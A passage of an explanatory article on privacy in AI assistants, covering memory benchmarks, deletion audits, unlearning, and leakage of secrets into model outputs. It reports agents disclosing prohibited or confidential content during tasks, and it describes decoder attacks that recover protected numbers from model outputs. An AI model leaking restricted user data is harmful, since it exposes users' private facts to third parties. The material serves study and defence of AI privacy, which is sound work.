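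Telling GPT-5 to put privacy first reduced its violations but also made it omit necessary information. Letting Qwen3 30B reason before writing reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness. SELFCI's results on this benchmark showed that training can also help. All the models in the table are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-5's violations rose steadily as they added inappropriate facts to its memory, and a product that saves information automatically keeps adding such facts.

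PersistBench tests 18 models on a related fault, in which a memory from one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another. The user is the one reading the answer, so this tests relevance more than secrecy. The median model failed on 53% of these cases. GPT-5.2 failed on 4%, Claude Opus 4.5 on 18%, and Qwen3-235B with reasoning on 91%. The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves, which are much higher than a typical user would see, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any of three replies was bad. A model that rarely misused memories didn't necessarily use them well when they were relevant. GPT-5.2 failed on 23% of the cases where a memory would have helped, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2%.

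Software can choose which memories reach the model, but filtering by relevance can also keep the model from using helpful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question, the strictest setting cut cross-domain failures from 50% to 0% but raised failures on helpful memories from 20% to 97%. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept every memory but sorted the list under headings such as "Health" and "Employment". When a model could add headings as needed, this sorting lowered cross-domain failures by an average of 8.8 percentage points and slightly improved the use of helpful memories.

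Neither method would help much with the thyroid restriction. A request for leave to attend a medical appointment is closely related to a memory about a medical condition, so a relevance filter would probably select the fact the user wanted to keep from the manager. To exclude it, the software needs information about who will read the email.

### Facts that no single session contains

Sometimes there is no restricted memory to exclude. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to note an appointment date. In another session, the user mentions the appointment's booking code. Later, the user comes across a public directory that lists the code under a counselling programme at a named clinic. Nobody says in any session that the user is having counselling, but the sessions together reveal the service, the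 place and the day.

Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 synthetic cases of this kind. Three checking models had to agree that no single session revealed the sensitive fact, and at least two had to recover it from the whole history. An agent then read the sessions in order, saved its own memories, and received an ordinary task that didn't require the fact, such as telling a letting office about a change of payment date. The model that wrote the answer, Qwen3.5-9B, had instructions not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

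With the full history in its context window, the model disclosed the fact in 22.9% of cases. With memories from six different systems, the rate ranged from 5.9% for LangMem to 13.9% for A-Mem. LangMem's rate was lowest mostly because, in about 40% of its attempts, at least one of the three details was missing from the memories that reached the model. When all three details were present, the rate was between 10.8% and 14.4% for every system.

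Memory can also make a connection easier to see. In 15 of A-Mem's 40 disclosures, the model had not disclosed the fact when it read the original conversations, apparently because extraction had since brought scattered details closer together. The researchers also replaced the names and identifiers that different records shared, which made it harder to tell that the records concerned the same person. Where the service, place and date all remained visible, disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% for A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% for MemGPT.

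A restriction on one item can't stop the assistant from revealing a sensitive fact that it pieces together from other items. Suppose the user has restricted the blood test and the assistant has deleted it. One unrestricted memory records an appointment with a Dr Patel on Thursday. Another contains a hospital staff list, which the user once pasted in to find a phone number and which places Dr Patel in endocrinology. Under the rule for combining labels, text made from two unrestricted sources is also unrestricted, so the software would let the assistant tell the manager about the endocrinologist. The product also couldn't have restricted the right memories when it saved them, because the appointment was harmless until the user pasted in the staff list.

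A restriction on meaning, such as "nothing my employer sees may mention my thyroid", does cover the inference, but enforcing it requires recognising that inference in the finished text. Yang and colleagues tried five protections, three of which are in the table. Their output filter was a second model that also received a description of what the task permitted.

| Protection | Disclosures, A-Mem | Disclosures, MemGPT | Completed tasks, A-Mem | Completed tasks, MemGPT |
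|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.9% → 13.2% | 11.1% → 5.9% | 20.2% → 20.2% | 18.1% → 20.9% |
| Masking personal details in memory | 13.9% → 0.0% | 11.1% → 0.0% | 20.2% → 5.2% | 18.1% → 7.0% |
| Output filter | 13.9% → 0.0% | 11.1% → 0.3% | 20.1% → 27.8% | 18.1% → 28.1% |

The output filter clearly did best, but the test favoured it in two ways. The filter was given what each task permits, which a real product would have to work out for itself. Completion also rose mainly on tasks that required the answer to leave out unrelated personal details, which is what the filter does, with no similar gain on tasks judged by their content. The result is still good evidence for checking outputs in the one situation where labels on separate items cannot work.

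### When other people use the same assistant

A family may share a voice assistant, and a personal agent may answer messages from a user's friends and colleagues. Someone else can then ask about the blood test. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with spoken conversations in English and Chinese. It is one of the few benchmarks in which users state a restriction on a particular fact. One speaker reveals a secret and says how to treat it, and then the same speaker or another one asks about it.

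In the simplest version, the speaker says something like "Do not share this with anyone", and the model should refuse everybody. In the second, the speaker says "Let's keep this between us", so the model should tell only the original speaker. In the hardest, the speaker gives no instruction and the model has to recognise that the fact is private. The table gives the share of correct decisions in English. Guessing would score about 50% in the last two versions.

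| Model | "Do not share this" | "Between us" | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 76% | 66% |
| Kimi-Audio, trained on the task | 88% | 84% | 78% |
| Text model told who is speaking | 97% | 88% | 85% |

Kimi-Audio often followed a flat ban but could not make an exception for the person who had told it the secret. Training largely fixed this, although the trained model's score on "between us" fell from 84% to 78% when the questioner had a similar voice. A smaller set of recordings by 18 volunteers gave broadly the same ranking. The speech models are from 2025, so the exact scores may be out of date.

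In the bottom row, Gemini 2.0 Flash read a transcript with a tag for each speaker and scored 88% on "between us". Given audio instead, it scored only 66%. So a good part of the difficulty was working out who was speaking, and that task could be given to other software, which can sometimes do it better. Wang and colleagues object that an outside permission system would need every possible speaker to register, or would have to keep people's histories entirely separate. That objection is fair for a kitchen speaker that guests use, but weaker for email and team chat, where each person already has an account.

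Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, builds on those accounts. The software records who was present when the agent learned each fact. Before it calls the model in a later conversation, it looks up who is present now. If V is the set of people in the current conversation and Aud(m) is the set who were present for memory m, the software adds the memory to the context window only if

V ⊆ Aud(m).

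This is the same test that FIDES applies to an outgoing message, but applied when the model receives its memories. Suppose the user told the agent about the blood test in private, planned a visit in a chat with their sister, and announced the date of the absence in a group with the sister and the manager.

| Memory | User alone | User and sister | User, sister and manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | Admitted | Excluded | Excluded |
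| Sister's visit | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded |
| Date of the absence | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |

If the software can't tell who is present, it gives the model only public facts. The manager can't get the model to reveal the blood test in the group chat, because the model hasn't read it. In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the model. Liu points out that this result follows from the rule, so it confirms that the software applied the rule correctly but is only weak evidence of how well the rule would work in real use.

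Memory systems also combine facts. *Authorization Before Context* had no general rule for who could see the results, but it withheld summaries of unclear origin from everyone except the agent's owner. A follow-up, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), restricts a combined memory to people allowed to see all of its sources, which is again Denning's rule. The owner can give another person access to a particular memory, but that permission doesn't extend to anything derived from it. Across 10,000 synthetic histories, none of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item, whereas ordinary retrieval put forbidden items into 82% of its contexts. Filtering by audience also raised the share of permitted evidence found by 30 percentage points, because forbidden memories no longer took up places in a five-item search.

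These results depend on correct identities and on a check on every path from memory to the model. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for memory shared by several people, tested usefulness, access control and deletion together and found existing designs brittle, even though they did well on ordinary recall tests.

Filtering by audience, as Liu describes it, also wouldn't help with the leave email. When the user asks for the draft, the user is the only person in the conversation, so the software admits every memory, including the blood test. The manager receives the email only later. Liu's guarantee covers what enters the model's context, but not what an agent then does with it. A product could extend the rule by counting the addressee as present while the model writes the email. The model would then have the date of the absence but not the diagnosis. For the letter to the doctor, the user would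 add the doctor to the blood test's audience.

### What "don't keep this" can change

When a user tells a model "don't keep this," only the provider can comply, because other software stores the conversation, backs it up and controls how long the copies are kept. If the model replies, "I won't keep this," it has no way to make that true. At best it can call a tool that removes a saved memory and tell the user which settings control the rest.

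Deletion controls act on the stored copies, but Jarin and colleagues found that these controls don't always work promptly. The researchers deleted all the chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about each attribute directly. The table shows the share of answers that disclosed the correct attribute, for accounts whose chats had contained no request to remember.

| Product | Chats deleted, saved memory kept | Both deleted |
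|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

After deletion, Claude and Gemini disclosed almost none of the details, but deletion made surprisingly little difference to ChatGPT and Copilot. ChatGPT still disclosed a history of ulcerative colitis, among other things. The researchers had chosen unusual details so that a model couldn't easily guess them, although a lucky guess is possible for something like relationship status. But on the Copilot accounts where users had pasted in text containing "remember", deletion cut the disclosure rate from 33.3% to 1.9%. The study used only two invented people, so it is hard to say what made the difference.

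The audit's 48-hour wait may have been too short to show whether OpenAI kept deleted facts permanently, because the company's stated practice in 2025 was to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The audit does show that deleted facts could still affect answers after 48 hours. Most people who say "don't keep this" would expect the product to stop using the data at once, even if the last backup takes a month to expire.

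*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a more exact standard called verified forgetting. The provider would name the stores that a deletion covers, including logs, summaries, search indexes and controlled copies. The provider would also state a limit on how much of the deleted content anyone could still recover through specified tests. An auditor could then check the provider's claim about deleting the blood test.

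In 2025, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford studied the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found that all six companies appeared to train models on users' chats by default, and that some kept the chats indefinitely. Users could often opt out, and that choice can also affect how long a company keeps the data. Under the consumer terms Anthropic announced in August 2025, it would keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days otherwise.

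Such a setting normally covers a whole account, so a user can't apply it to just one document. A user who is happy to contribute recipes and spreadsheets but not a blood test has to change the setting, use a temporary chat, or delete the conversation afterwards. All three require finding a control outside the chat. A provider could instead have software recognise "don't keep this" in the chat, ask the user to confirm, and then exclude the conversation from memory and training.

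Even a provider that intends to delete a chat may not be free to do so. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers suing it for copyright infringement wanted the chats as possible evidence. The order overrode the deletion requests of users who had no part in the dispute. OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, but it still had to keep some of the data it had already set aside. The order didn't affect customers whose agreements with OpenAI meant that it stored none of their data. A sticky policy wouldn't have protected the other users, since a court can order a company to keep both an encrypted file and its key.

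### What a later model may have learned

If the conversation enters a training set, the restriction may enter with it, but only as more text to learn from. Training adjusts the weights to predict the blood test results and the instruction "use this only for the letter" in the same way. It creates no link between them that would make the instruction limit how the model later uses the results. Opting out afterwards keeps the chat out of future training but doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

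Models are most likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, so the risk for a blood test that one person pasted once is probably small. Providers may also remove names and identifiers before training. But the user can't confirm any of this, and if a model has memorised the result, removing it is difficult because the model's knowledge is spread over weights that also encode other information. The UK's data protection regulator warns in draft guidance, quoted by Jarin and colleagues, that erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting it.

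Retraining a model without the data is the dependable method, but it is far too expensive to repeat for each request. Researchers have therefore developed unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it no longer produces particular information, but the information often remains in the model. In experiments that Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, models unlearned with methods that aimed to preserve their general ability still retained an average of 21% of what they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding them undid much of the change.

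If the adjusted model doesn't reveal the blood test when asked, that doesn't prove the information is gone. It is much easier to leave a conversation out before training starts, when it is still a separate file, than to remove it afterward. To do that, the provider has to record the restriction with the stored chat and check that record each time it assembles a training set.

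## Can a model that has read the data keep it out of its writing?

A provider can delete stored copies of the blood test, but the result is still in the context window while the model writes the leave email. Training and output checks both depend on the model being able to read the result and then write as if it hadn't. Under SELFCI's definition of the ideal, the forbidden facts should not change the probability of any word. Leaving out the word "thyroid" falls well short of that. Even an email with no medical detail could be slightly vaguer or more apologetic because of what the model had read, and anyone able to detect the difference would learn something.

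### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", and told them not to mention it or hint at it in any way. Each model then wrote a short story on any topic. A reader, normally another copy of the same model, received two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

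No story contained its secret word, but readers still correctly matched stories to words up to 79% of the time. One story written with "violin" as the secret included the description "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". The table shows how often readers chose correctly.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid its themes | Secret in the user's message | Short jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
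| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% | 89% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 80% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 94% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 56% | 50% |

A score far below 50% is also a leak. When GPT-5.4 was told to avoid the secret word's themes, readers of its stories were wrong 91% of the time, so anyone who knew this could reverse their answers and be right 91% of the time. Most models responded to that instruction by writing about something conspicuously far from the word. When the secret was "patience", Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives too fast. For every secret except "lighthouse", Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse. When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

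Avoiding the themes did help against a reader who had to name the word without any options. With up to 20 guesses, readers named it in 45 of 210 attempts after the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 after the stronger one. A manager who suspects nothing faces this harder task, but one who already wonders about a thyroid problem only has to judge whether the email fits, which is closer to the task of the reader with two stories.

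For four of the five models, stories leaked the secret more when it was in the user's message, as a blood test pasted into a chat would be, than when it was in the system prompt.

Short jokes didn't reveal the secret, mostly because models reuse them. Opus 4.6 wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Five-paragraph essays leaked clearly only from Llama 4, at 71%. Holtzman and West suggest that the secret can influence each free choice, such as a setting or a character's job, when the options are otherwise about equally good. A leave email involves few such choices because it needs little more than a greeting, a date and a request, so it probably leaks much less than a story, though the experiment didn't include emails. A long, chatty update to a colleague would involve more of these choices.

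Better models may not solve the problem. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed no detectable leakage, but one with 70 billion reached 84%. The most successful remedy was a decoy, a second word for the model to focus on instead. When Llama 4 was given a decoy, readers of its stories detected the real secret no better than chance, but they detected the decoy 71% of the time. In an email requesting leave, a decoy might replace a hint of thyroid disease with a hint of some other illness, which would mislead the manager.

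### Why an unused fact leaves traces

A model has to keep track of a subject to avoid it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for signs of this inside three small open models. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to detect concepts such as "knife". The probes detected a concept much more strongly when the prompt prohibited it than when the prompt left it out, though less strongly than when the prompt asked for it. They also analysed the writing of one model. It never named the prohibited concept, but its text was slightly closer in meaning to the concept, by 0.012 on their similarity score, than text written without the instruction.

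Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that telling a model not to mention something could make it more inclined to do so, and that longer unrelated text after the instruction strengthened this effect. A long conversation may therefore not weaken it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), however, provides some evidence that a model can hold a concept without letting it affect the text. Anthropic's models copied out a sentence while told to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Most still represented the word internally when told not to think about it. In older models, a trace of a word they had been asked to think about lasted until the final layer, the last stage of calculation before the output. In Claude Opus 4.1, the trace had faded to the normal level by then. But copying a sentence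 involves no choice of what to write, and the later Opus 4.6 still leaked its secrets when writing stories.

A fact can influence unrelated text even when the model hasn't been told to keep it secret. *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that a concept mentioned in connection with one person affected what models wrote about another. When Holtzman and West gave models a word without asking them to hide it, readers matched the stories of four of the five models to the word 97% to 100% of the time. For most models, then, the instruction to hide the word reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it.

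### Numbers that models avoid

The stories leaked through their themes, which a careful person might notice. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, looked for traces that nobody would notice by reading. They gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it secret. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number but answered harmless requests, such as one for a list of random numbers. The researchers then tried to recover the secret from those answers using a decoder, a small language model trained on answers that the same commercial model had written when given known secrets.

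In the best cases, it recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% by chance. For Gemini's eight-digit secrets, it got 41% of the individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance. It detected no information about secrets of four or more digits from two smaller or faster models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast.

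Fairoze and colleagues propose that the main cause is suppression, a model's tendency to avoid the value it has to protect. They measure it as

S = 1 − (how often the protected number appears) ÷ (how often it would appear by chance).

If a model produces two-digit numbers evenly, each should make up 1% of them. Opus 4.6 had a suppression score of 0.63, so its protected number made up about 0.37%. A single list shows almost nothing, because a model choosing evenly would leave any particular number out of a list of 20 about 82% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for a list of 500. Someone could identify the secret number by noticing that it is missing or rare, but only with many outputs and a good idea of what the model normally writes.

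Two further results support this explanation. When the context contained several numbers of the same length, the decoder could recover only the one the model had to protect. Longer and more emphatic instructions also made the secret easier to recover from some models. The table gives the share of digits the decoder got right for two-digit secrets, where chance is 10%.

| Model | One-line instruction | Standard instruction | Long confidentiality policy |
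|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.4% | 43.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 42.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5% | 70.3% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4.6% | 5.1% | 5.8% |

The comparison used only ten test secrets and a decoder trained on the standard instruction alone. A decoder trained on the one-line instruction might have recovered more, so the table may exaggerate how much the wording matters. Across the eight models, suppression was closely correlated with leakage, but mainly because the resistant models hardly suppressed anything. It doesn't explain every difference between models, since GPT-5.4 suppressed its secrets slightly more than Opus 4.6 did and leaked less.

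These results seem to conflict with the stories, in which an instruction to keep the secret usually reduced the leak. The likely reason is that a word like "violin" steers a story towards music, and a prohibition weakens that influence. A random number has no such influence, so the prohibition itself creates the pattern. A blood test is more like "violin", since it could easily influence an email about a medical absence. A user should therefore still state the restriction, though a long, forceful version may not be safer than a short one.

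### Traces that a judge can't read

Most output checks and privacy benchmarks rely on a judge that looks for a fact stated or implied in the text. Fairoze and colleagues compared such a judge with a trained decoder on more realistic data, using personal memories and writing tasks from CIMemories. For each task, they gave Opus 4.6 a random selection from 15 facts about one invented user. The judge and the decoder were then used to predict whether a particular fact had been in Opus's context when it wrote the message.

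The measure was advantage, the share of facts in the context that a method detected minus the share of absent facts that it wrongly reported. The judge detected 8.2% of the present facts and wrongly reported 2.4% of the absent ones, for an advantage of 0.058. The decoder detected 63.8% and wrongly reported 31.9%, for an advantage of 0.319. In one email about changes in productivity at work, the model mentioned four days' leave for a court case, and both methods detected that fact. The context also included the fact that the user had read two books about adoption, which the decoder correctly reported even though the email mentioned neither the books nor adoption.

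The judge misses such cases because it reads each message by itself, and nothing in this email implies an interest in adoption. Any evidence would be in small differences between this email and those the same model writes when it hasn't seen that fact, which the judge doesn't have.

Still, the decoder's success with the adoption books may have been luck, since it also wrongly reported nearly a third of the absent facts as present. When Fairoze and colleagues adjusted it to make this error for only 2.4% of absent facts, the same rate as the judge, it detected only 14.0% of the facts that were present, though this was 1.7 times as many as the judge detected. The test covered only one invented user and one model.

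Another test put a single secret digit in the context of 178 real user requests. After software removed every digit from Opus 4.6's replies, a decoder that compared their meaning still identified the secret 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, statistics on reply length were enough to identify it 41% of the time. A digit is an easy secret to identify because there are only ten possibilities, but the results show that a secret can leave a trace in a reply's length or style, which a search for forbidden content would miss.

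### How much the manager could learn

The manager who receives the leave email can't do what the decoder did. Training the decoder for its best four-digit result took about 200,000 outputs from the public model. The decoder also had to be built for a secret of known length, and the model needed an instruction that identified a specific value to protect. Almost all of the leakage of longer numbers came from requests for structured lists of numbers, while open-ended writing leaked almost nothing. Fairoze and colleagues did not try to recover secrets in free text, which have no fixed list of possible values. But a decoder trained once can work against every user of the same model, so training one could be worthwhile for someone who collects the outputs of many people.

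A rough calculation shows why the number of outputs matters. If a reader chooses correctly 79% of the time between two equally likely options, each text multiplies the odds by about 79 ÷ 21, or 3.8. A manager who thought there was a 2% chance of a thyroid problem would raise that estimate to about 7% after one such text, and to about 94% after five if the texts were independent. Emails from one assistant are not independent, and each probably leaks far less than a story, but an assistant that writes to the same manager every week still reveals more than one that writes once.

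Plain disclosure, which anyone can read without a trained decoder, is a more immediate danger. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary software. When prohibited content was displayed next to what the agent needed, Claude Opus 4.7 disclosed it in 33.3% of the tasks it engaged with, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 94.4%. Opus 4.7 was among the models that disclosed the least. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three people into a status update for a colleague.

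No one appears to have repeated the story or number experiment on newer models. The results for GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast show that such leaks aren't inevitable, but larger models tend to leak more, which is a reason not to assume that the latest ones are safe.

### Giving the writer less to read

A complete defence would make the model's outputs the same whatever the protected value is. Fairoze and colleagues think developers could train for this when the possible secrets are few and known, for example by teaching a model to produce a protected PIN as often as any other number. They see no clear way to do this for ordinary language. The secure option is to have the email written by a model that has received neither the blood test nor anything derived from it.

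*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) compared withholding data from a model with instructing the model to protect it. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, paraphrased court judgments that contained names, dates and case numbers. An attacker who knew the rest of the document then tried to pick the true details from five candidates. The attacker was right 63% of the time when the model had read the details and been told to protect privacy, and 28% of the time when software had removed the details first. Chance was 20%, and the attacker probably still beat it after the details were removed because of clues in the surrounding text.

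Withholding made the paraphrases less faithful. Perplexity, which here measures how poorly the model predicted the original document, rose from 1.03 to 1.46, where 1 is a perfect score. Thareja and colleagues therefore tried a compromise, which runs the model once with the sensitive details and once without them, and mixes the two sets of probabilities for the next word:

p = λ · p_with + (1 − λ) · p_without.

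The software chooses the largest λ that keeps p within a set distance of p_without. If λ is 0, the details have no influence, as if they had been withheld. For the leave email, the software could let the blood test shift the wording a little, but not enough to make "endocrinology" likely.

The compromise gained little in these tests. At its most permissive setting, perplexity improved only to 1.43, and the attacker was right 29% of the time. Its mathematical guarantee is also weak. Apart from a small chance of failure, the details can change the probability of a complete output by at most a factor of e^ε, but ε was between 16 and 66, and even e^16 is almost nine million. The attackers did far worse than the guarantee would allow, so the evidence for practical protection comes from the experiments. The guarantee also covers only details that someone has marked as sensitive.

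Such methods can also take a lot of computation. *InvisibleInk* (2025) reports that the best earlier method for a related guarantee took at least 100 times as much as ordinary generation. According to *DP-MIND* (2026), existing methods have not systematically solved the problems of scale and usefulness for million-token contexts. For now, withholding the data from the model is simpler and about as useful.

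Systems that separate a planner from the model that reads restricted text already withhold data in this way. Another design, AirGapAgent, uses one model to select the data a task needs and gives the agent only that data. For the leave email, the selecting model would read the whole conversation and pass on "Thursday, morning only". Since that model has read the blood test, its selection could also carry a trace of the test, but the risk is small because, as with the stock jokes, a date and a length of absence leave the model very little to choose.

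Withholding data from the writing model has to cover what the model can look up as well as what it is given. *GapLeak* (2026) points out that limiting the data an agent may use doesn't put more sensitive sources out of its reach. If the agent that writes the leave email can search the user's files, it can find the blood test. In the paper's tests, instructions to use as little data as possible prevented only part of the disclosure and reduced the number of completed tasks. A check at the moment of submission prevented most of the unauthorised disclosure without reducing that number further.

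### When the writer needs the data

The model has no reason to withhold anything from the letter to the doctor, and the leave email needs only a date. In less clear cases, someone has to decide what data the task requires. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this decision among the unsolved difficulties of limiting an agent's data. What the task requires may also become clear only after the work has begun.

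Suppose the user writes, "Ask my manager for anything that would make work easier until the treatment starts working." An overactive thyroid can make people hot, shaky and tired, so a helpful email might ask for a cooler desk and more breaks. Only a model that has read the result can suggest these, but the manager might guess the diagnosis from the list. No way of dividing the work avoids this, because the clues are in the requests themselves. The product could show the user the possible requests and let them decide which are worth the risk.

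Some restrictions cannot be enforced by withholding the data from the writing model. To follow "Summarise it, but don't quote it", for example, the model has to read the document. The user then has to rely on the model's training and on an output check, which could at least compare the summary with the original wording.

In an ordinary chat, withholding also means giving up the convenience of one continuous conversation, because the application would have to start a separate context for the leave email. The new context would lack the blood test, but it would also lack the manager's name and the user's preferred tone unless the selecting model passed them on. If that model left out something important, the email would be worse, and the user might not know why.

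A writing model without the result can also make mistakes that an informed one would avoid. If it is asked for a convincing leave request but given no reason for the absence, it might invent a dental appointment, so the software should tell it to give no reason. It may also copy the title of the clinic's calendar invitation into the email, because it can't recognise a hint about a result it hasn't seen.

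This is a good reason to keep a separate output check that has access to the blood test. The writing model never receives the result, so its drafts can't draw on it. The check can still recognise hints that came from elsewhere, but it must not reveal the diagnosis to the writing model. If it explained its decisions to that model, as PolicyGuard's verifier does, a remark such as "this suggests a thyroid problem" would put the diagnosis in the model's context, and the next draft could leak it. The check should instead remove the revealing phrase or show it to the user, who already knows the diagnosis.

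## Can labels pass through a model without blocking too much?

Withholding data from the writing model works only if someone knows in advance which data the task needs. Often an agent has to open several documents to find out, and their labels must then pass through a model that has read them all. In an ordinary program, labels can be tracked by reading the code. If one line adds two numbers and the next prints a third, the printed number doesn't depend on the other two. A language model has no such lines to inspect, and its attention mechanism draws at least slightly on every earlier passage to compute each word, so any sentence could depend on anything in the context window.

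The safe assumption, which FIDES makes, is that every output depends on everything the model has read. The result is label creep.

### How the list of recipients empties

Suppose the user asks an agent to read the week's files and send their sister a summary of which evenings are free. The agent opens five documents in turn. The table leaves out the user, who is allowed to read all five.

| Document opened | Who may receive it | Who may receive the summary |
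|---|---|---|
| Calendar | {accountant, doctor, manager, sister} | {accountant, doctor, manager, sister} |
| Train tickets | {accountant, manager, sister} | {accountant, manager, sister} |
| Payslip | {accountant, manager} | {accountant, manager} |
| Project plan | {manager} | {manager} |
| Blood test | {doctor} | {} |

Once the agent opens the payslip, it can no longer send the summary to the sister, even though the free evenings all come from the calendar. After it opens the blood test, it can't send the summary to anyone. The order in which it opens the documents doesn't change the result, and nothing it reads later can make the sister an allowed recipient again.

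This gets worse quickly as a task uses more documents. If each document's list includes a given person with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that the person is allowed to receive a summary of n documents is pⁿ. When p is 0.8, that is about 33% for five documents and 1% for twenty.

Labels block less when each one covers a smaller unit of data. *AgentKernel* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, compares one label for a whole session with a separate label for each item in memory. A session label covers every source, but it is impractical for an interactive agent because a restriction on one blood test also applies to an unrelated recipe in the same session. Labels on separate items avoid this only if the software correctly identifies each item's sources, and an attacker can write text that makes those sources hard to tell apart.

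Better tracking can remove a block only when the output doesn't depend on the restricted data. The summary for the sister contains nothing from the blood test, so better tracking could release it. The request for a morning's leave does depend on the thyroid result, so it would stay blocked even with better tracking, unless someone decides to allow it.

The first kind may be less common than the table suggests. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined places where open-source programs call a language model, filling in plausible values for the inputs. Only 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, so the safe assumption was right about most of them. But programmers tend to put only what a task needs into a prompt. A forty-turn chat about a letter, a recipe and a spreadsheet probably contains much more material that any given reply doesn't use.

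### Keeping only the labels that mattered

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a four-step method for keeping only the labels of documents that influenced the reply.

1. The model reads all the documents and writes a reply.
2. The software sets aside the documents with the most restrictive labels and calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same reply without them.
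3. If the reply remains almost as likely, the software drops those documents and tries to drop more.
4. The model writes a new reply from the remaining documents. The software releases this reply, with the label of those documents only.

The test in the third step uses perplexity, which is higher when the model finds a text less likely. The software may drop documents if

perplexity(reply, remaining documents) − perplexity(reply, all documents) ≤ λ,

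where λ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. A list of free evenings would be about as likely without the blood test. A sentence about the endocrinology clinic would be much less likely, so the software would keep the blood test and its label.

The fourth step guarantees that the new reply contains nothing from a dropped document, not even a hidden trace. If the software wrongly drops a document that the reply needed, the reply will be worse, but the guarantee still holds. A small leak remains because the decision to drop the blood test depended on what the test said.

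Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2, which is now very old. For questions that came with 14 documents, each with its own label, the method found exactly the right sets of documents 86% of the time. It did less well on news articles. With the smaller model, it loosened 57% of the labels it could have, but in 23% of those cases it had dropped an article that the answer needed. With the larger model, the figures were 39% and 19%. Accuracy also depended heavily on λ, and a value that suits one kind of document may not suit another.

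The method can be slow because it may have to test many subsets of the documents. Fourteen documents with unrelated labels have 16,384 possible subsets. But if the only labels are "restricted" and "unrestricted", one test and one rewrite are enough.

Skipping the rewrite is faster, but then a mistake about influence can cause a leak. Xu and colleagues identify two situations in which common measures of influence go wrong, one of which is duplication. If the diagnosis appears in both the blood test and a covering letter, removing either one leaves the reply just as likely, so a method that removes one document at a time may score both as having no influence. When they added two more copies of an input, the score for distinguishing it from an irrelevant passage fell from 93–97 to 54–69, where 50 is chance.

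High confidence can also hide a document's influence. Some methods measure how much a tiny change to a document would alter the next word's probability. This measurement contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave the word. If the blood test raised the probability of "endocrinology" to 99.9%, the factor is 0.001, and the test appears to have almost no influence even though it decided the word. For about one in five outputs of the model Qwen3-8B, p averaged more than 99%.

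Their own tool, Sightline, measures attention instead, because in a standard model information moves from one position in the text to another only through attention. A model can attend to a passage without using it, so they trained Sightline on examples to tell the difference. They also proved that weak attention can't rule out influence. Sightline therefore uses labelled examples to set its threshold so that, on average, it misses a chosen share of true influences in similar programs.

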